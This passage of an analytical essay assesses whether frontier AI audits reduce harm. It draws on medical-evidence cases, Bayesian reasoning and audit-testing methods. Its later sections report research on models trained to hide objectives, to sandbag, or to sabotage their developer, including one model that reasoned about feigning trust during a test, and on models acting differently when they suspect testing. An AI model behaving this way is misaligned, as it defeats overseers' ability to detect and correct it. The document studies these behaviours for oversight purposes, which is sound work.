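In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, Howick (2011) objects that good comparative studies are often sufficient by themselves. Doctors used aspirin for a century before anyone identified how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully understand how general anaesthesia works. Insisting on a mechanism can also lead to deaths. Ignaz Semmelweis had comparative evidence that antiseptic procedures reduced a deadly fever among new mothers, but other doctors rejected his findings, arguably because they had no germ theory to explain them.

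Defenders of the thesis reply that it requires only that a mechanism exist, not that anyone know its details. Enough well-run trials with a large effect can establish that a mechanism exists by ruling out every other plausible explanation. Howick finds this reply circular, because the trials would then be the only reason to believe in the mechanism. The reply does protect the thesis from the aspirin example, but it also makes the thesis much less demanding.

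A plausible mechanism can mislead even when a correlation supports it. In several studies, women who took hormone replacement therapy after the menopause had less heart disease than women who didn't, and researchers had a plausible biological explanation. A large randomised trial then found more heart disease among women who took the hormones, with the concern clearest for those over 60. Howick notes that the earlier data contained a warning sign, because women who didn't take hormones were also more likely to die by homicide. Hormones could hardly explain that, so the two groups probably differed in other ways. Similarly, developers that volunteer for audits may already be more careful than those that don't.

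The two sides of this dispute would currently reach much the same verdict on AI audits. In EBM+, a method of assessing medical evidence based on the Russo–Williamson thesis, assessors grade the correlation and the mechanism separately on a seven-point scale from "established" to "ruled out", then give the causal claim the lower of the two grades. An assessor might generously grade the mechanism of AI audits "arguably true", but without any comparison of harm with and without audits, the correlation could hardly be graded above "speculative", and so neither could the claim that audits reduce harm. Howick would accept the claim without such a comparison only if the mechanism passed strict tests.

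### Two tests for mechanistic reasoning

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson proposed these tests in *Evidence-based mechanistic reasoning* (2010). They argued that doctors can count a mechanism as evidence that a treatment works if the reasoning meets two conditions:

1. The chain from the treatment to the outcome is "not incomplete". As Howick later explained, this means that researchers have identified the mechanisms involved and know how they behave under the treatment.
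2. The reasoning allows for complexity, including the role of chance and the possibility that the treatment also sets off opposing effects.

One objection is that hardly anything passes this test, and that people who have overlooked a mechanism won't know their chain is incomplete. Howick concedes much of this. Every swallowed drug involves the body's metabolism, and one diagram of part of it has 49 explanatory notes, some of which mark what isn't known. Pharmacologists have listed 67 drugs that sometimes worsen the condition they are meant to treat.

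Howick replies with a case he thinks does pass. A large goitre, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can obstruct the airway. Radiotherapy shrinks goitres, and a smaller obstruction makes breathing easier, so doctors could conclude that radiotherapy would help these patients breathe. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that it did.

This is a good example, but doctors used the mechanism only for the last step, from a wider airway to easier breathing. Earlier clinical studies had already established that radiotherapy shrinks goitres and is generally safe. Aronson, one of the three who proposed the tests, has since written that it is "a capital mistake" to justify an action by its mechanism without first showing that the expected outcome occurs.

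### The heart drugs that raised mortality

A heart attack can leave the heart prone to extra beats, which sometimes develop into a fatal rhythm disturbance. Drugs such as encainide and flecainide suppress these extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would prevent sudden deaths. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, set out the steps in this reasoning: the body absorbs the drug and carries it to the heart, the drug reduces the extra beats, and the steadier heart is less likely to fail suddenly.

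The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which began in 1987, tested this belief. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, the researchers gave encainide or flecainide to 755 patients who had survived a heart attack and had frequent extra beats, and a placebo to 743 others. They stopped after following patients for an average of ten months because those on the drugs were dying at 2.5 times the rate of those on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5).

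*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats. Doctors had therefore been right about most of the chain, but the drugs also made fatal rhythm disturbances more likely. Safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked flecainide to such disturbances, particularly in people with heart disease.

The possible benefit was small, which made the mistake easier to make and more harmful. Howick and colleagues report that 1.2% of patients on placebo died of a disturbed rhythm or cardiac arrest during those ten months, compared with 4.5% on the two drugs. Even a perfect drug could have saved only about one patient in 80, so a side effect that killed a few patients in a hundred was enough to make the drugs do much more harm than good.

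Like extra heartbeats, the number of faults that AI developers fix is a surrogate measure. A regulator who judged safety by that number could make the same error as a doctor who judged a treatment by its effect on extra heartbeats.

Some philosophers draw a different lesson from CAST. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* describes the argument of one of them, Holman, who blames massive bias from the drug industry's sponsorship and denies that the case shows statistical evidence is better than evidence of mechanisms. If he is right, the case resembles AI even more closely, because developers supply most of the public evidence about whether they fix the faults that testers find.

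### The prison visits that increased offending

"Scared Straight" and similar American programmes took teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, on prison visits to see life inside and meet adult inmates. The organisers expected the visits to deter the teenagers from crime.

Cochrane's *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* covers nine trials with 946 participants, nearly all of them boys or young men. The reviewers could combine official records of offending from seven of these trials. The visits multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). In a hypothetical group of 100 teenagers, if 40 would have offended without a visit, about 53 would offend after one. The visits still increased offending when the reviewers left out a trial with poor randomisation, or one that had lost track of many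 participants.

CAST's doctors had good evidence for most of the steps in their causal chain, whereas the organisers of the prison visits had assumed the crucial one, how teenagers would react. The trials don't establish why the visits backfired, but they are a reason for caution about the claim that AI developers will take more care because they expect an audit. That claim is also a guess about how people will react to a threat, and managers could respond in ways that legislators haven't foreseen.

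### Why nobody needs a trial of parachutes

A strict demand for trials can also be absurd. In the satirical paper *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, Smith and Pell (2003) searched medical databases for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. They wrote that readers could either accept that "common sense might be applied" in exceptional circumstances or volunteer for a trial in which some people jump without a parachute.

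The joke has a serious point, and supporters of untested policies often make the same argument. But parachutes differ from most policies in at least three ways.

A parachute works through a causal chain of only two steps. The canopy slows the fall, and a slower landing does less damage. Physicists understand the first step well, and everyone has experienced the second.

Parachutes also have an enormous effect on survival. Smith and Pell mention that people have survived falls of more than 10,000 metres without one, but these survivors are famous because they are so rare. No plausible difference between people who jump with parachutes and people who fall without them could explain such a large gap in survival. People therefore have strong comparative evidence about parachutes as well as a mechanism, even though nobody has run a trial.

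Finally, people know what can go wrong with a parachute and roughly how often. It may fail to open or may injure its user. According to the website *Philosophy of Medicine*, the United States Parachute Association recorded 120 skydiving deaths between 2008 and 2015, only five of them due to equipment failure. If parachutes posed a danger large enough to cancel their benefit, people would have noticed it long ago.

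| Case | Length of the chain | Size of the expected benefit | Opposing effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parachutes | Two well-understood steps | Near-certain death becomes a small risk | Known and rare |
| Heart drugs in CAST | Several steps, most of them confirmed | At most about one patient in 80 over ten months | Partly known, underestimated |
| Prison visits | Short, but the crucial step was a guess | Uncertain | Unknown until the trials |
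| AI audits | Five steps, none measured | 10% yearly risk becomes 8.7% in the invented case | Suspected, unmeasured |

### How AI audits compare

AI audits are much more like the heart drugs than like parachutes. A parachute's effect depends on physics, but most of the five steps in an audit's chain depend on the decisions of people with something to lose. A developer, for example, may hire lawyers and negotiate the terms of the audit.

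In the invented case of five developers, audits lower each developer's yearly risk by 13.4%, or 1.3 percentage points. This is about the same as the largest benefit the CAST drugs could have had. An opposing effect would not have to be large to cancel it. The benefit would disappear if developers whose audits went well became a little less careful and this raised their remaining risk by about 15%.

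Some narrower claims about audits meet these criteria much better. Suppose an auditor shows that an attacker can take over an AI agent by a particular method, the developer changes the software, and the auditor finds that the method no longer works. No randomised trial is needed to conclude that the change blocked that attack. The causal chain is short, the effect is plain, and further tests can look for side effects. This resembles the goitre case, in which direct evidence supported almost the whole causal chain.

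It does not follow from this claim that yearly audits make serious incidents less likely. Attackers may switch to another method, for example. Advocates can therefore be quite confident about particular repairs while being uncertain whether the policy reduces serious incidents.

### How far each kind of evidence should move opinion

An untested mechanism still deserves some weight, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how much. In the invented case, suppose that audits either work, reducing risk by 13.4%, or have no effect. A state official initially thinks there is a 30% chance that they work. All the probabilities in this calculation are also invented.

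The official then reads reports that developers have fixed faults found by outside testers. Such reports are 80% likely to appear if audits work and 60% likely if they don't. By Bayes' rule, the official should now believe that audits work with probability

(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.24 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 36%

The reports are true and encouraging, but they raise the estimate by only six points because the official would probably have seen them anyway. Developers fix many faults whether or not this prevents an incident, and they are happy to publicise quick repairs. Evidence changes a belief only to the extent that it would have been surprising if the belief were false. If no such reports had appeared, the official should have lowered the estimate from 30% to 18%.

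Collecting more of these reports helps less than it seems to, because they mostly come from the same few companies and testers, who choose what to publish for the same reasons. Ten independent reports, each with the same probabilities, would together raise the estimate from 30% to 88%. With these reports, after the first few, another is almost certain to appear whether or not audits work, so it should hardly change the official's estimate.

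Next, some auditors take part in a pilot in which organisers plant known faults for them to find. The auditors are 70% likely to pass if audits work and only 20% likely if they don't. The effect is easiest to see in odds, the chance that audits work divided by the chance that they don't:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | audits work) ÷ P(evidence | audits don't work)

The official started with odds of 3 to 7. The reports multiplied these by 0.80 ÷ 0.60, or 1.33, which made them 4 to 7, a probability of about 36%. The pilot is informative because the auditors could easily pass or fail. A pass would multiply the odds by 0.70 ÷ 0.20, or 3.5, which would make them 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. A failure would lower the probability from 36% to 18%.

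The 20% is the weakest number here. It assumes that when audits don't work, it is usually because auditors can't find the faults. If it is usually because developers ignore the findings, useless audits could pass the pilot quite often. If their chance of passing were 50%, a pass would raise the estimate only to 44%. A pilot that tests detection is therefore much less persuasive to someone who doubts that developers will act.

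People may also reject the 30% starting figure. They might start at 50% if they are swayed by the fall in injuries after California's random workplace inspections, or at 10% if they are swayed by the failure of Scared Straight.

| Starting figure | After the reports | After the reports and a passed pilot |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 34% |
| 30% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | 57% | 82% |

The two pieces of evidence together multiply everyone's odds by 4.67, so these people still disagree at the end but agree about how much they have learnt. After the reports and a passed pilot, anyone who started above about 18% will think that audits probably work. After the reports alone, only someone who started above 43% will think so. An advocate who cites only repaired faults is therefore relying mainly on readers who were already fairly convinced.

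The calculation leaves out the possibility that audits increase the risk, which CAST and Scared Straight suggest nobody should rule out. To include it, an official would give it its own starting probability and estimate how likely each piece of evidence would be if it were true. Reports of repaired faults would be weak evidence against it, since developers could repair the faults auditors find while neglecting more dangerous problems.

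## Can auditors find the faults they are paid to find?

When an auditor misses a fault, usually nobody knows until the fault does harm. Audit reports therefore can't show what share of faults auditors find. Estimating that share requires testing the auditors.

### Four ways to test an auditor

The most direct way to test whether an auditor can find faults is to plant some and count how many it finds. The organiser of such a seeded-fault test should be independent of the auditor, but needs the developer's help to build a copy of the system that contains the faults. The auditors and the employees who answer their questions must not know what the faults are or which copies contain them. A developer that wanted to keep a lenient auditor could plant easy faults or give the auditor hints. The auditor could also cheat by reporting everything that looks odd.

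Back-checks by a second team, like those in Gujarat, test whether the auditor reported accurately, but they won't reveal a fault that the measurements can't detect. A regulator should organise them, because auditors who chose their own checkers might choose friendly ones. The auditor must not know which results the second team will repeat, and the second team should not know what the auditor reported. If an auditor invents five results and the second team repeats a random 20% of all results, it has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of catching at least one invented result. Back-checks fail if the teams collude or the developer changes the system between visits.

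A regulator could also have two auditors examine the same system separately. Comparing their findings shows how much the result depends on who did the audit, and gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Neither auditor should see the other's work until both have filed their reports, because secretly exchanging notes would make them look more reliable than they are. A developer can cause the same error by steering both towards the same documents.

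Laboratories that test blood or drinking water take proficiency tests. An organiser sends identical samples to many laboratories and often scores each result as

*z* = (*x* − *X*) ÷ *σ*

where *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the accepted value and *σ* is the spread that the organiser considers acceptable. A score above 3 or below −3 usually counts as a failure. For AI, an accreditation body could give every audit firm the same set of prepared models and count the faults each firm found, which would show how the firms compare. The firms must not know the answers. Ideally they would not know which job was the test either, because they could assign their best people to it. American rules forbid medical laboratories to send test samples to another laboratory or discuss their results with one before the deadline. AI audit firms would need a similar rule, and the organiser would need new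 models for each round in case the old answers leaked.

### How much a score reveals

Suppose an auditor finds 14 of 20 seeded faults, a detection rate of 70%. With so few faults, luck could have changed the score considerably. A standard way to express this is the Wilson interval:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded faults, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 14 out of 20, the interval runs from about 48% to 85%. If the auditor found 140 of 200, it would run from 63% to 76%.

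In the invented case of five developers, the audits cost $50 million a year and the auditor's detection rate of 0.5 is a guess. With this test's result in place of the guess, and the invented values for the other four links unchanged, the audits would cut each developer's yearly risk from 10% to about 8.1%. But given the test's interval, the risk could be anywhere from 7.7% to 8.7%, and the cost per incident avoided could be anywhere from about $440 million to $775 million. This uncertainty would remain even if the state knew the other four values exactly.

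Testing an auditor again on the same fault adds less information than testing it on a new one. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted one fault in each of 24 copies of models that predict how stroke patients will fare. They fixed the answer key and judging rules in advance, then had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit each copy three times. It found the fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. If the runs were independent, the uncertainty interval would be 88% to 99%. But the three runs on each copy always agreed, so the 72 runs were only as informative as 24 trials, and Liu and Yang gave an interval of 80% to 99%.

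### Hidden problems in language models

Frontier AI is harder to audit than the stroke models, which were small statistical programs. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of whether auditors can do it. The researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the process that rewards it during training, and to conceal that objective. Four teams of people then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). With only four teams, the 95% interval for the success rate is 30% to 95%.

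People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Anthropic built AI agents that could. One agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. It won the same game in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. A different agent, which held hundreds of test conversations, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts. Anthropic developed the first agent on the same game it used for the test, so the 13% and 42% rates may not hold elsewhere.

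AuditBench is a much larger set, with 56 models. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and was trained not to admit it. An AI agent that could only converse with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. The scoring was generous, because the agent could make ten guesses per run and needed only one to be right.

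How the researchers planted the behaviour mattered even more than the tool. Averaged across the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest kind of model, which had learnt its behaviour from documents describing it. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest kind, which had learnt from example conversations and was then trained more strongly not to confess. An auditor's detection rate therefore depends heavily on which faults the organisers choose.

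*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to a real pre-release audit. Anthropic researchers trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher who helps run the company's real audits had two hours to tell them apart, using the results of an automated agent's conversations with each model. He classified all five correctly. The agent's own reports and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs, because the evidence against the other two got lost when the agent summarised thousands of transcripts.

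This is encouraging, but the saboteurs had no training in hiding what they were doing. The auditor was also an Anthropic employee who knew the company's tools and models well, so an outsider might have done worse.

### Why false alarms count

An auditor who flagged every system as dangerous would have a detection rate of 100% and be useless. The organisers of a test should therefore include some clean systems and report the share of them that the auditor wrongly flags.

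Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) show in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that auditors can fail badly at detecting sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. One team prepared five models, two that sandbagged and three that were harmless but had distracting quirks. Another team, of three or four people, spent up to 160 person-hours trying to tell which were which. It caught one of the two sandbagging models but wrongly accused all three harmless ones, so its 50% detection rate overstates how well it did. With up to 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models, it still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than tossing a coin.

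False alarms matter most when dangerous faults are rare. In an invented example, 10 of 100 systems have a dangerous fault, and an auditor catches 70% of these but also flags 20% of the clean systems. The auditor raises 7 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so only 28% are correct. If the auditor flagged just 1% of the clean systems, almost 90% of the alarms would be correct. A developer that has investigated many false alarms may also be slower to act on a real one.

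Deciding what counts as a false alarm can be difficult. In Liu and Yang's experiment, 60% of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check failed a test fixed in advance. Most of these turned out to be real irregularities that were too small to pass, and only 15% of the 1,089 described something that wasn't in the model. An auditor may also find a genuine fault that nobody planted. Organisers should check each unexpected finding on the system itself instead of marking it wrong because it isn't in the answer key.

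### How detection changes with access

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured detection and false alarms together at several levels of access. Some developers let customers adapt a model by training it further on their own data, and a malicious customer can use this to remove the model's safeguards. An AI agent audited 13 adapted models, eight of which were malicious. It audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, each time judging whether the model was malicious and giving it a risk score. The table shows how many audits of malicious models raised an alarm at each limit the researchers set on false alarms.

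| What the agent could use | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the model before and after training | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| The customer's training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Both | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Both, plus a test of harmful requests adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| All the tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

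Conversations alone were nearly useless, because many of the malicious models misbehaved only when a user wrote to them in a particular way, which the training data helped the agent work out. The detection rate with all the tools is less reliable than it looks. Each set of tools was tested in only 100 audits of harmless models, so the difference between the 6.2% in the first column and the 56.2% in the second comes from a single false alarm.

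More access didn't always help. In AuditBench, interpretability tools did worse than the best conversational ones, and on the models trained hardest not to confess, agents did worse with them than with no extra tool. Agents often left a useful tool unused or followed false leads from it. In the sandbagging game, by contrast, being allowed to train the models helped. Training on one correct answer restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved some harmless models, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart.

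These results support giving auditors the training data and a copy of the model that they can retrain, provided they have a method for using them. But most of the evidence comes from AI agents. Anthropic warns that its agents sometimes struggle where a person wouldn't, so the same access could help a human team either more or less than it helped the agents.

### Are planted faults like natural ones?

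Planted faults can be too easy to find. Researchers usually create them by training a model intensively on one narrow behaviour, and *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found signs of that training inside 33 test models. Ordinary training mixes many kinds of data and would probably leave much fainter signs. The auditors in most of these games also knew there was something to find, so they had a reason to keep looking, whereas a real auditor may stop after a week of finding nothing.

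Test models can also be too hard to audit. The team that prepared the sandbagging models was trying to defeat the auditors, as a malicious developer might. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that developed the same fault by accident might reveal it in its written reasoning. Clumsy training can also damage a model in ways that hinder the auditor. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes test models that had learnt to answer only "yes" or "no", so an auditor who asked for an explanation got none. In two published collections of test models, one interpretability tool revealed more about the models that had kept more of their general abilities.

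Nobody knows which of these effects is larger for frontier models, so auditors who detect 70% of planted faults could detect a higher or lower share of natural ones. Organisers can reduce the uncertainty by planting faults in several ways and, as Wang and colleagues recommend, checking that the models otherwise behave normally. They could also give auditors an old version of a system that contains a real fault the developer has since found. These faults would be natural, but they may be easier to find than those still hidden, because someone has already found them.

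### Estimating what two auditors both missed

Two auditors can provide some information about natural faults without anyone planting any. Suppose auditor A finds 12 real faults in a system, auditor B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. A found 6 of B's 10 faults, which suggests that A finds about 60% of all faults. If so, the 12 faults that A found are 60% of the total:

total faults ≈ (A's faults × B's faults) ÷ faults in common = (12 × 10) ÷ 6 = 20

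Together they found 16 different faults, so they both missed about 4. Ecologists call this method capture–recapture and use it to count fish by marking some and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. If the auditors had both found 5 of the same faults, the estimate would be about 7 missed, and if they had both found 7 of the same faults, about 2.

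The method assumes that A's chance of finding a fault doesn't depend on whether B found it. This is doubtful, because some faults are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a system has 25 obvious faults and 100 subtle ones, and each auditor finds 80% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 30 faults. If they work separately, they should have about 17 in common, 16 obvious and 1 subtle. The formula gives a total of about 53 faults, including 10 that neither auditor found, but the actual number they missed is 82.

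The formula will instead overestimate the total number of faults if the auditors specialise, for instance if one concentrates on computer security and the other on the model's behaviour, because they will find few of the same faults. False alarms also inflate the estimate. The estimate doesn't include faults that neither auditor has any means of detecting.

In Liu and Yang's experiment, all three audits of one copy missed its flaw, and all three audits of each of the other 23 copies found the flaw. Anyone who compared two sets of audits without the answer key would have seen the same 23 flaws in both and concluded that there were no others. Two auditors who use the same AI model could also miss the same flaw, and comparing their findings would not reveal it.

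Agreement about whether a system passes can also be misleading. If two auditors each passed 90% of systems at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Two auditors who each passed 90% of systems and agreed 90% of the time would have a kappa of only 0.44, or (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82).

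In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried something like a second audit by running some of their own safety tests on each other's public models. Anthropic says OpenAI's results helped it learn about limitations in its own models, which suggests that a second team with different tests can find what the first missed.

### Models that behave differently when tested

All these methods depend on the model behaving for the auditor as it does for everyone else. In one of the sabotage transcripts, the model's written reasoning included the possibility that a request was a test, and that refusing it might build trust and so allow more sabotage later. That model's training had given it a hostile goal, but ordinary models also respond to signs of who is using them.

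In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks under 280 user identities, including well-known AI researchers, celebrities and ordinary people. With the well-known AI researchers, the models' stated confidence that they would act as they had said fell by 1.4 percentage points on average, and their confidence that they could solve hard problems fell by 1.5 points. The effect was larger for some individuals, reaching 5 points on the first measure for one researcher. A smaller comparison of 24 models from several developers found shifts in the same direction in most of them.

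An average shift of this size would hardly change an auditor's detection rate, and the experiment did not show models hiding dangerous behaviour from auditors. But the models rarely mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, and the newest Claude and GPT models almost never did. An auditor who relied on that reasoning would probably miss a larger effect too.

One precaution is to run the same test under several identities, including ordinary ones, and compare the results. Organisers can also plant a fault that depends on the user. For example, one behaviour planted in AuditBench was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The agent that could only converse rarely found this behaviour, but one tool uncovered it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

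Experts disagree about how much watching models in normal use would help. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors must "find a way to sample the model when it doesn't think that you're looking". Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objected that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both are probably right, because samples of real use can show whether a test was realistic but contain few of the rare situations that auditors most need to test.

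### What an audit report must disclose

Readers can't interpret a detection rate unless they know how the auditors got it. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) propose that every audit report describe six things: who the auditors are, what they examined, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. They also propose that auditors justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations for each.

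Staufer and colleagues examined 20 reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Only 7 specified the access, computing power or time that the evaluators had. Only 3 gave any details about selection, contracts or conflicts of interest, and these were mostly about people hired for comparison with the AI, not about the evaluators. None listed conditions, such as further training of the model, under which its findings would no longer hold. The 2026 report on the Hugging Face attack disclosed far more about access, time and payment, so practice may be improving.

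An auditor who claims to find 70% of faults should also disclose:

- how many faults the organisers planted, of what kinds and by what method
- how many clean systems the test included, and how many of these the auditor flagged
- how many guesses the auditor could make
- how many of the trials were repeats on the same fault
- who knew the answers, and whether the organisers fixed the scoring rules in advance
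- which of the access, staff and time in the test a paying client would also get

A weak auditor could score well on an easy test, or a good auditor could do well with tools that its real clients never allow.

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, tested their own audits of five safety benchmarks on two models and found five ways that software details could produce a conclusion without leaving any sign in the published numbers, though none of their results met their own standard for confirmation. Auditors should therefore let somebody else inspect their code and raw results. Organisers of tests for auditors can't publish the planted faults while they still need them, but they could let a regulator inspect the faults in confidence, and publish them once they have been replaced.

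## Can a study show that audits change behaviour or reduce harm?

An auditor who does well in a detection test may still make no difference if the developer ignores the report. Comparing the number of serious incidents at audited and unaudited developers won't give an answer in time to be useful, because there are so few frontier developers and serious incidents are so rare. Researchers have a much better chance of answering narrower questions, such as whether a company's safeguards work better after an auditor has examined them.

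### Why incident counts will not settle it

A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that really exists. To compare two groups with yearly risks *p*₁ and *p*₂, researchers need about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

developer-years in each group, where a developer-year is one developer observed for one year. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power.

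In the invented case of five developers, audits lower each developer's yearly risk from 10% to 8.7%, or more exactly 8.66%. The formula gives

*n* = 7.85 × (0.0900 + 0.0791) ÷ 0.0134² ≈ 7,300

The two groups together need about 14,700 developer-years. Five developers provide five a year, so the study would take almost 3,000 years. If audits halved the risk, each group would need about 430 developer-years, and the study would take about 170 years. Even if audits eliminated the risk, each group would need 70 to 80 developer-years, depending on the statistical test, and the study would take about 30 years.

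Levine, Toffel and Johnson were able to study the effect of workplace inspections in California because they could compare 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 matched ones, all in industries where injuries are fairly common. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. A study of five AI developers would have too few companies and serious incidents to detect a 9% fall in those incidents.

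A clean record is also less reassuring than it looks. Suppose the state introduces audits and its five developers then go four years without a serious incident, which makes 20 developer-years. The highest yearly risk compatible with this record, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the *p* that solves (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

So four clean years would not even rule out that the risk had risen from its original 10%. Surgeons face the same problem when they estimate the risk of a complication they have never seen. For samples above 30, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended using 3/*n* as a shortcut for the upper limit. The 20 developer-years here fall below that threshold, and the shortcut would give 15%, which is slightly too high.

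An upper limit isn't a best guess, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that using one as a cautious estimate can backfire when someone has to base a decision on it. It recommends stating what one believed beforehand and then updating it on the data. Suppose an official's starting estimate is 10%, and 20 developer-years then pass without an incident. If the 10% rests on evidence worth 100 developer-years with 10 incidents, the estimate falls to 10 ÷ 120, about 8.3%. If it rests on evidence worth only 20 developer-years with 2 incidents, it falls to 5%. Starting with no opinion still requires a choice, because two standard ways of doing so give 4.5% and 2.4%.

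These figures all describe the risk under audits, not how much of the change in risk audits caused. The chance of four clean years is 16% if audits work as in the invented chain and 12% if they do nothing. Seeing four clean years would therefore raise an official's belief that audits work from 30% to about 37%, hardly more than the invented reports of repaired faults did.

Official statistics may be even less complete. In the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, most kinds of "critical safety incident" involve death, injury or at least $1 billion in damage. An attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably count only if the agents had also deceived their developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. From 2029 the state's emergency agency would report yearly totals without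 naming companies, and individual incident reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so an outside researcher couldn't match incidents to audits.

### Natural experiments under the current laws

Researchers who can't run an experiment can sometimes use a comparison that a law has created by accident. Economists have several designs for studying such natural experiments, but none works well with current laws.

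A researcher could compare states by measuring the change in harm in Illinois after 2028 and subtracting the change in states without an audit law. But developers sell the same models everywhere. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, the laws of Illinois, California and New York reach any developer whose models are accessible to users there, which covers practically every major developer in the world. A developer that repairs a safeguard after an Illinois audit repairs it for users in Texas too, so researchers can't use Texas to estimate what would have happened without the law.

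Illinois, California and New York use the same core regulatory template, except that only Illinois makes audits compulsory, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). If each state had its own developers, researchers could learn a good deal about audits by comparing the states.

Comparing the same developers before and after 2028 doesn't help much either. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* lists compulsory safety frameworks, incident reporting and whistleblower protections as starting on the same day as the audits. Any of these could change the amount of harm, and so could the models, which will be more capable by then.

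#### The revenue threshold

Illinois requires audits only of frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. A company with revenue of $510 million is probably much like one with $490 million, so a difference in harm between companies just above and just below the threshold would be good evidence of the law's effect. Researchers call this a regression discontinuity design. It needs many companies close to the threshold, because companies further from it differ more in other ways.

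Frontier AI doesn't have many companies near the Act's threshold. National Law Review expects the Act to cover only a handful of developers at present, and the largest earn many times the revenue threshold. Mondaq reports that analysts expect about 30 models to exceed the law's computing threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, but one company may train many of these. In 2028 there might be one or two companies near the threshold, or none.

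Even with hundreds of companies, the comparison would estimate the combined effect of audits and other legal duties. California and New York use the same revenue figure, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, so a company that crosses it takes on those duties as well as audits. The comparison would also provide little evidence about the richest developers, whose models are probably the most dangerous.

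#### Staggered starts

If developers enter an audit system at different times, a study can compare those already in it with those still waiting. Illinois staggers entry slightly, because a company that qualifies after the start of 2028 has 90 days before the duty begins. But every developer that qualifies earlier starts on the same date, and those that qualify later will be young, fast-growing companies whose risks are changing for reasons other than the audits.

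A state could create a better version by bringing five developers into the audit scheme one at a time, in random order. There are 120 possible orders, so if audits had no effect, the chance that improvements would match the actual order more closely than any other would be under 1%. Even five companies could therefore provide a valid test, but only if the outcome changes often, such as the time they take to repair security faults. The design would not work for serious incidents, because the researchers would expect at most three over six years.

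Developers might also prepare before their turn. Levi and colleagues advise clients to consider a trial audit before the law requires one. Trial audits would make the "before" period more like the "after" period, so the study would underestimate the effect.

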